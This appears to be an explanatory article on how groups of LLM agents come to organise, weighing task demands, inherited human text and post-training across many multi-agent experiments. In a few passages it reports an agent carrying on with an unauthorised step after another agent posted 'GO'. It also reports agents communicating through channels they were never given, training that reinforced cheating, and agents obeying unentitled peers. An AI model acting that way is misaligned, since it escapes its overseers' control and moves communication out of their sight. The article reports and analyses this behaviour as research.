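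Social insects have a division of labour and something like a quorum, though they had no designer and the queen does not hand out assignments. Honeybee scouts advertise possible nest sites by dancing, and they dance longer for better ones. The swarm prepares to move once enough scouts have gathered at one site. In ant colonies, a worker takes up a task when the need for it passes some threshold, and small differences in threshold between workers are enough to produce specialists.

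Programs can also divide up work without messages. The planning agents in *Too Many Cooks* infer from a partner's movements which part of a recipe it is preparing, then decide whether to help or do something else. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues used only rewards to train agents that had no language to gather apples in a simple game. The agents learned to attack each other more when apples were scarce, so the same learning method produced different social behaviour under different conditions.

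Specialists and collective decisions clearly don't require human text. These cases offer much less support for the idea that a group will produce a manager on its own.

### Cleaners, eaters and an idle cook

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, ran a similar test with language models. In their game Cleanup, seven agents share an orchard and a river. Apples grow back only while the river is fairly clean, but cleaning earns no apples. The agents chose from menus of actions such as "eat apple" and "clean dirt", with no role labels. They were copies of one small model, each with its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training could change.

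Training rewarded the team as a whole. The researchers ran four games at a time and gave each game the score

A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is the team's total number of apples, μ is the average over the four games and σ is their standard deviation. If the teams collected 40, 60, 80 and 100 apples, the scores would be about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training then made every agent's choices in the high-scoring games more likely and its choices in the low-scoring games less likely. Nothing in the formula rewards an agent for cleaning or for having a role.

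Untrained teams collected no apples, even with the menus. Trained teams built on Qwen3-4B averaged about 93 apples per game over five training runs. In the run that Mao and Perrault examined for roles, three agents ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate nothing, and one hardly moved. The eaters' counts add up to about 175, nearly twice the average for a game, so they can't describe a typical game. We also don't know whether other training runs produced the same split.

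The task alone wasn't enough to produce lasting roles. When all seven agents shared one adapter, they behaved alike and averaged 0.1 apples. When they had private adapters but wrote out their actions freely instead of choosing from a menu, they collected about 60 apples, but all seven ate and no lasting roles formed. The agents had to be able to become different from one another, and the menu apparently made it easier for each to settle on one kind of action. Ordinary copies of a model have no private weights, so the result may not apply to them.

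Mao and Perrault also trained pairs of cooks to make onion soup in two kitchens. In the first, each cook could reach everything needed to make soup alone. The pair delivered 6.8 soups per game on average without passing each other any items. One cook used about 69 per cent of its choices to load onions, while the other waited 72 per cent of the time. Working alone, one delivered four soups and the other two. In the second kitchen, one cook had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window. The pair delivered 7.57 soups there, and neither cook could deliver any alone.

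This fits the task-demand explanation well. But pairs could succeed in the second kitchen only by passing items across the counter, so the hand-offs show that the agents could learn to cooperate, not that they preferred to. The first kitchen is more revealing, because a human pair would probably have found something for the second cook to do.

In a third game, an apple patch died for good if agents ate its last apple. Untrained teams destroyed all six patches by about step 200. Trained teams kept about 2.5 patches alive until the game ended at step 400, because roughly two agents harvested while the others waited. They did this without a quota or a vote, although the shared reward had removed much of the temptation to overeat that makes people need quotas.

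All the models had learned from human text before this training began, so the experiment doesn't rule out its influence. But the untrained teams' failure at Cleanup suggests that what they had learned from it wasn't enough. The new training was also post-training, but it rewarded apples and soup rather than cooperation itself.

### Fifty agents with nothing to do

If the task produces the organisation, removing the task should remove the organisation. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave fifty agents personas and memories but no goal. The agents could use a public feed, private messages and shared workspaces, or do nothing. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total.

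In every run, the agents first contacted many others and then narrowed down to a few. Alisch and colleagues counted a pair as lasting if the two agents were in contact in at least seven consecutive hours. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs among the fifty agents became lasting. A typical agent kept about three lasting partners and had 58 per cent of its lasting contact with one of them.

The same pairs also tended to form in different worlds. Twenty-three pairs appeared in at least four of the ten worlds, whereas about 12 would be expected from how sociable each agent was. Similar personalities did little to predict which pairs would last, so the homophily that Lai and colleagues suspected in their cocktail-party simulation was mostly missing here. Pairs lasted more often when both agents expressed similar and unusually strong emotions or traits at first contact, but how much they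 talked at that point predicted lasting contact better.

Alisch and colleagues didn't measure leadership, so we can't conclude from their study that agents without a task don't form leaders. Their network statistics cover how densely the agents were connected, how much they clustered, and how often direct messages went both ways. They don't show whether one agent directed others or whether agents kept distinct roles. About 82 per cent of direct-message links went both ways, which looks more like conversation than orders, but links would also go both ways if workers were replying to a coordinator.

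A simple first check would be the network's centralisation:

C = Σ (d_max − dᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

where dᵢ is the number of partners that agent i has and d_max is the highest such number. If fifty agents all deal with one coordinator and nobody else, C is 1. If they form 25 separate pairs, C is 0. The researchers' contact records should be enough to calculate it. A high value would still only identify a hub, not a leader.

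In a separate world, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, but it stopped talking before the end. This is only one case, but the persona was evidently not enough to keep the agent talking, let alone leading.

Whether agents kept only a few lasting partners also depended on the model. With the same personas, agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash kept 39 lasting partners each and those on GLM-4.5-Air kept 23, though each model had only one run. Neither group had a task, so the lack of one can't explain the difference between them.

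Alisch and colleagues think that the pairs may be specific to worlds without goals, and that a shared task would produce broader networks. The inheritance argument could also account for the pairs, because the platforms resembled social media and private chat, where most human text is conversation. A better comparison would use the same fifty agents and platforms in every run, but give half the runs a job that needs all the agents. If coordinators appeared only in those runs, the platforms could not explain the difference.

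### Why human arrangements may not suit agents

People hold meetings partly because they can't copy what is in their heads, and they keep specialists because it takes years to train one. Operators can copy an agent along with its context. If the task alone determined how groups organise, agents that can be copied this way should need fewer handovers and fixed roles than people do. In most experiments, however, agents can't copy themselves and can only write to each other, so their situation is closer to that of human colleagues.

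Committees may also be less useful to copies of one model. If each of five members has a 70 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 84 per cent of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as one member alone.

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) draws on simulations and the records of real agents. It reports that groups imitating human organisations often did worse when their structure added handovers that lost information, discussions among agents that made similar errors, or extra checking. Groups did better with a shared, lasting record that every agent could inspect. Liu calls such groups only a partial analogue of human organisations, because prompts, memory and permissions hold them together instead of trust or employment.

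These results count against a simple version of the task-demand explanation. If agents choose a human arrangement where a shared record would work better, the needs of the task can't fully explain the choice. But designers have often imposed the human arrangement themselves. The evidence for inheritance would be stronger if agents formed a committee on their own and kept it after seeing that it didn't help.

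No single designer organised the agents on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Yee and Koh (2026) analysed three weeks of activity by 90,704 of them in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, first released in March as *Molt Dynamics*. They grouped the agents by their position in the network of replies and mentions. About 93.5 per cent were barely active and on the periphery, 4.9 per cent were active contributors, and 66 agents were highly connected hubs.

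A small core and a large periphery can form wherever a few members post much more than the rest, so this structure doesn't mean that the core members gave anyone instructions. Yee and Koh's role labels also imply little, since an "initiator" is an agent that writes many posts relative to its other activity.

Yee and Koh also looked for joint problem-solving. Among 60,045 technical threads, they found 164 with at least three agents, five comments and a duration of 30 minutes. They scored each thread from 0 to 1, giving weight to code, tests, valid syntax and the quality of comments. Only 11 of the 164 reached 0.5. Compared with similar threads by single agents, the difference was

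d = (average for joint threads − average for single-agent threads) / standard deviation = −0.88

If the scores follow a bell curve, an average joint thread scored below about 81 per cent of the single-agent threads.

Yee and Koh describe this as the cost of coordination, but warn that the joint threads probably dealt with harder problems. The score also favours threads that contain code. A group that correctly diagnosed a fault without posting code could score badly, while an agent adding to its own thread may be more likely to post code. Successful joint threads averaged 21 participants, against 9.4 for the others. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that working together made agents perform worse, and even weaker evidence about why they worked together.

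In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), other agent groups achieved better business results than single agents on 12 tasks for a simulated consultancy and a software team, but followed the rules for their behaviour less closely. The researchers designed these organisations, whereas Moltbook's threads formed by themselves, so the two studies together can't settle whether spontaneous organisation helps.

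### A general problem with a familiar answer

The two explanations are compatible. The task may determine whether agents need to coordinate, while human text influences how they do it. Agents that share a limited number of submissions need some way to take turns, but they could use a timetable, a lottery, an auction or a coordinator who tells others to stand by. If several of these would work, agents are more likely to use the one that appears most often in the human text they were trained on.

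The advantage is greater because agents have to agree. Puranam and colleagues note that people can coordinate only if they act as though they could predict one another's actions. Copies of one model that have all learned what a coordinator does can predict one another without discussing it first. An agent that writes HOLD, for example, doesn't have to explain the rule. A better but unfamiliar arrangement would take every agent time to read, and they might interpret it differently. Human text may therefore allow agents to organise in cases where, without it, they would recognise the need but fail to agree.

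The combined account makes different predictions from either explanation alone.

| What researchers change | Task-demand explanation | Inheritance argument | Combined account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents no longer need one another | They stop organising | They still organise if the channel looks like a workplace | They mostly stop organising |
| Training text describes different institutions | They organise in the same way | They organise differently | They still organise when they need to, but differently |

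Existing evidence mainly shows what happens when the task changes. Mao and Perrault's cooks passed items only where they had to, and Eichhorn and colleagues' agents mostly communicated more when they had problems in common. Testing the effect of human text would require models trained on different text.

A cheaper experiment could use existing models. Researchers could let teams of agents form queues under a limit on submissions, then announce halfway through that the limit no longer applies. Agents that had queued only because of the limit should soon stop. If they kept assigning turns for hours, the limit could no longer explain it. They might still be following the old assignments in their records, so the researchers would have to clear those assignments for some teams to check.

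## Training to cooperate and to follow instructions

Developers also train models to be helpful and, increasingly, to work in teams. This post-training could produce organisation in two ways. Assistant training rewards a model for doing what people ask, so an agent tends to accept assignments, and any agent that gives orders gains followers. This would mainly explain why agents follow. Agent training can reward a model directly for delegating and for working with other agents, which would mainly explain why some agents lead.

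### Agents that do as they are told

*Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) says that agents report too much and comply with any instruction as a by-product of training on human ratings. Guo and colleagues had small teams of agents do household jobs, such as preparing afternoon tea, in a simulated home. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2 70B, all now long out of date. They did not compare these models with versions that lacked such training, so their explanation was a guess.

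Their own results suggest that the agents were just as ready to give orders. In a team of one GPT-4 and two GPT-3.5-turbo agents without a leader, about half of the messages tried to influence what a teammate did, and fewer than a tenth asked for guidance. The first figure may overstate how often the agents gave orders, because it also counts requests for help. When the prompt named a leader, over 60 per cent of the leader's messages gave orders, and the other agents gave fewer than they had without a leader.

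Agents' willingness to follow instructions doesn't determine which of them leads. If three agents all give instructions and obey every instruction they receive, each has two sets of orders to follow. Guo and colleagues saw something like this in leaderless teams, where agents sent conflicting messages and interrupted one another's work. Naming a leader made GPT-3.5-turbo teams about 10 per cent faster. GPT-4 teams were about 5 per cent faster with a leader, but that difference could be due to chance.

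In another version, the researchers asked the agents to elect a leader. GPT-4 agents often voted for a teammate. GPT-3.5-turbo agents ignored the request, and the researchers think their alignment training was probably the reason. If so, post-training can suppress a form of organisation as well as encourage it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more recent example from the July 2026 message board. An agent stopped because it recognised that its next step was unauthorised. Another agent posted GO and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. The second agent had no more right to approve the step than the first. But the first agent may also have wanted to continue anyway, in which case the message only gave it an excuse.

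Current agents don't obey every instruction. Some agents on the board refused to take part, and GPT-6 Luna agents left a stranger's request for data unanswered. But agents seem to be bad at judging who is entitled to give them orders. OpenAI says its agents are "not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with", and it is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This training could be used to test whether self-appointed coordinators gain followers because agents are compliant. If so, they should gain fewer among models with the new training than among otherwise similar models without it.

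### Agents that wait to be addressed

Assistant training might produce plenty of followers and no leader, in which case a group would never start because every agent would be waiting for instructions. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *OpenLife*, when they set up six agents on the open internet, each with a memory and a budget but no assigned task. The agents used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the researchers followed them for about twelve weeks.

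Masumori and colleagues counted a chat message as a reaction if someone else had written within the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. At first, almost all messages were reactions. The standard prompt of the software they used described each agent as a personal assistant, included the line "You have no independent goals", and encouraged the agent to stay silent when idle.

In late April, the researchers removed those instructions and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. They also changed the labels in the transcripts that the agents read from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other", so an agent no longer saw its own past words labelled as an assistant's. Spontaneous activity then rose steeply. From 9 May, when the researchers began giving each agent a basic income of $15 a day, the agents wrote less in total, but a large share of their messages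 was still spontaneous.

The models' weights did not change when the prompt did, so post-training had not made the agents incapable of taking the initiative. It may have taught them to wait when their context describes them as assistants. A simpler possibility is that the agents followed instructions throughout, since the first prompt discouraged initiative and the second invited it. Masumori and colleagues made several changes in quick succession and say they can't separate the effects. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers could give two sets of agents identical instructions and change only the words "Assistant" and "User" for one set.

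The six agents also came to occupy different positions in the group. The others addressed sami most often, and liv addressed others the most. The agents built a system for vouching for one another's identity. These developments are hard to attribute to the new prompt, because the agents ran on different models and the researchers kept adding tools, often at the agents' request.

### Rewarding a model for delegating

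Some developers now train models to direct other agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a model that can create subagents, give each one a task and combine their results. Moonshot updated only the main agent during this training. The subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, so the training taught the main agent to delegate and relied on subagents that already followed instructions.

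During training, the main agent tended to fall back on doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. The company therefore used a reward with three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first part rewards the main agent for creating subagents, the second for subtasks the subagents complete, and the third for the quality of the final result. Without the second part, the model could earn rewards by creating subagents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the model was rewarded only for the final result.

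Moonshot also limited the number of critical steps, which measures how long a job takes when subagents work at the same time:

critical steps = Σₜ (main agent's steps + slowest subagent's steps)

where the sum runs over the stages t of the job. Suppose that a job takes one agent 40 steps. If the main agent uses one step to start four subagents and each does ten steps of the work, the total is 11. If one subagent does 37 steps and the others do one each, it is 38. The limit therefore favours an even division of labour.

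Moonshot's model used more subagents in parallel as training went on. The prompts never told it to, although Moonshot chose tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within the limits. Post-training can therefore produce delegation in a model that otherwise tends to work alone. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the finished model scored 78.4 per cent with subagents and 60.6 per cent without them. These scores indicate that delegating helped the trained model, but they don't measure how much more it delegated than before. Moonshot has not published the full details of the training, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), so outsiders can't easily repeat it.

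Other researchers train the subordinates as well. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains the main agent and its subagents together, rewards them for the team's result, and divides the credit according to what each subagent's report contributed. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains a single model to work at every level of a hierarchy, so it learns both to assign tasks and to carry them out. Copies of such a model would all have practice in leading and following. But in these systems an agent creates its subagents for a task, whereas a coordinator on a message board has to persuade agents that already have their own tasks to follow it.

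Running more subagents at once doesn't necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many subagents different models ran at once, and how much time this saved compared with running the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

Newer models may not delegate unless someone tells them to. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had to improve a server that runs a language model, and were scored on the income it earned. When the agents were free to use subagents, neither started one. Sol repeatedly reminded itself not to use them unless explicitly asked. It may have learned this rule in post-training or read it in the instructions that came with its software. Either way, an agent that follows instructions closely may fail to organise because nobody told it to.

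When the experimenters required subagents, Sol created 18 and gave each a small piece of the existing server to improve. In Sol's own tests, the resulting server scored between 1.99 and 2.61, while a server that Sol had redesigned alone scored 4.26 within two hours. With the subagents, Sol avoided this kind of redesign because one of them had warned that it was not a safe change. An agent in charge can therefore defer to a subordinate, even when that means giving up its best plan.

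### What OpenAI rewarded before July 2026

The message board of July 2026 is the best-documented case in which training to delegate may have carried over to agents that nobody had put in a team. OpenAI confirms that in some training tasks, models could delegate work to other agents, which could then communicate with one another. In most tasks, agents were supposed to work alone, but OpenAI found rare cases during training in which agents that had not been given the ability to delegate or communicate used channels it had not intended to communicate anyway. It believes this began as a generalisation from the multi-agent training.

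According to OpenAI, the communication often began when an agent left a note for itself. Other agents found the note and realised they could collaborate there. The agents with the shared store in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment made contact in much the same way, and they also didn't need to start out intending to communicate.

It is less clear that OpenAI's training rewarded the use of a shared channel. The company reports that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. If the messages helped agents finish their tasks, training would have reinforced the habit of sending them. But OpenAI says explicitly that training reinforced cheating, and doesn't say the same about the messages.

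The notes that accumulated in the shared system could also explain the increase. Agents that arrived later had more to find, so they might have communicated more even if the model's habits had stayed the same. Researchers could separate this effect from that of training by placing early and late versions of the model in identical, empty systems. If the late version still communicated more, the training would be responsible.

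Persistence probably mattered too, because an agent that gives up early has little reason to look for other agents to work with. Redwood Research calls the main model highly persistent, and OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. METR and its partner concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so their outside investigation can't establish how training contributed. The account of training comes mainly from OpenAI, which has the best access to the evidence but also an interest in how people understand the incident.

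### The same model before and after post-training

Researchers could separate the effects of pretraining and post-training most directly by comparing groups of a pretrained-only model with groups of the post-trained version of the same model. No published study appears to have done this for leaders, roles or votes. Ashery and colleagues found that models without fine-tuning could settle on a shared name, but their game involved no assignments or procedures.

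Better comparisons exist for agents working alone. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained-only models the record of a programming job in progress and had them continue it in the usual agent loop. The table compares two of these models with their post-trained versions on 500 programming tasks.

| | Qwen3.5-35B, pretrained only | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, pretrained only | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
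|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Tested its work | 86% | 97% | 77% | 100% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
| Explicitly submitted a solution | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |

The pretrained-only models already did much of what an agent does, but less reliably and with help that the post-trained models did not need. Each record began with three steps written by a post-trained model, and the software gave the pretrained-only models a hint if they repeated themselves or submitted too early. Qin and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as descriptive.

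Models described as "pretrained only" may also now have read more than human writing. Qin and colleagues built a model and added records resembling agents' work in the third of five pretraining stages. Its success rate rose from 10 per cent after the second stage to 27 per cent after the third, although they also trained it on longer texts in that stage. A pretrained-only model could have learned from records like these to assign subtasks.

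The record's format also made a large difference. On a sample of 100 tasks, the pretrained-only Qwen model solved 33 per cent when the record combined headings with simple tags and 4 per cent when it was in JSON, a strict format for exchanging data. A group test would have to rule out an unfamiliar format as the reason a model failed to organise. The first posts on the board would also have to be neutral. If they already assigned jobs, a pretrained-only model might continue the pattern even if it had no tendency to start it.

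Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, had pretrained-only and post-trained models talk in pairs for ten turns. When two copies of Mistral 7B had a cooperative conversation, the pretrained-only version used 436 different words or parts of words and the post-trained version used 1,210. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B showed smaller differences in the same direction. They studied vocabulary and repetition rather than who proposed or followed a plan, but their results suggest that small pretrained-only models may repeat themselves too much to hold a useful meeting.

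### Selection from a repertoire

A defender of the inheritance argument can accept that post-training matters and reply that it only selects from behaviour that pretraining supplied. A common form of reward training penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point. Under ideal conditions, the probabilities of two behaviours a and b change as follows:

P_after(a) / P_after(b) = P_before(a) / P_before(b) × e^((r_a − r_b) / τ)

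Here r is the reward for each behaviour, and τ describes how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. As an invented example, suppose an agent delegates once for every 1,000 times it works alone. If the extra reward for delegating multiplies that ratio by 1,000, the agent will delegate half the time.

Suppose the agents could use either a coordinator or a lottery to settle who goes first, both methods earn the same reward, and the model is nine times as likely to propose a coordinator before post-training. Under the formula, that ratio is still nine to one afterwards. Post-training could therefore explain why agents organise at all, and pretraining could explain which of several equally useful forms they choose.

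Evidence from a much simpler task fits this account. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models for one-word answers in 96 categories and identified the most common answer in each across 105 models. Among the most popular answers in each category, models that had only been pretrained already ranked the most common one first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance. Training on example responses then raised the rate at which one of these models, OLMo 3.1 32B, gave that answer from 23 to 54 per cent. Some of the increase came from the model learning to answer the question at all.

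With this narrowing, the chance that two copies answering independently both give the common answer rises from about 5 per cent (0.23²) to 29 per cent (0.54²). Post-training may therefore be one reason why copies choose the same branch name and understand each other's short messages so easily.

What a model learns in pretraining can also survive later training. In Tice and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the benefit of pretraining on text about well-behaved AI persisted after all the models received the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples.

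Binz and colleagues found that newer generations of Qwen models predicted people's choices better after pretraining alone, but that the gap between pretrained-only and post-trained models grew. Selection could widen this gap if developers reward behaviour that is uncommon among people, such as endless patience.

The reply is trivial if "repertoire" means anything that a pretrained model could write, because a large model gives almost every sentence a small probability. So it matters how likely the behaviour was beforehand. If a model delegates once in 1,000 attempts, about 90 per cent of batches of 100 attempts contain no delegation for training to reward. Moonshot's extra reward for creating subagents addressed this kind of problem. When developers have to work that hard to draw out a behaviour, they deserve much of the credit for it, even if pretraining made it possible.

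Guo and colleagues' work gives a small hint of how far the repertoire extends. They had language models review a team's performance and propose better ways to organise it. The best proposals were a chain of agents, a pair of leaders and leadership that changes over time. People have long used all three structures, although Guo and colleagues describe them as rare in human societies. The Roman Republic, for example, had two consuls and replaced them every year.
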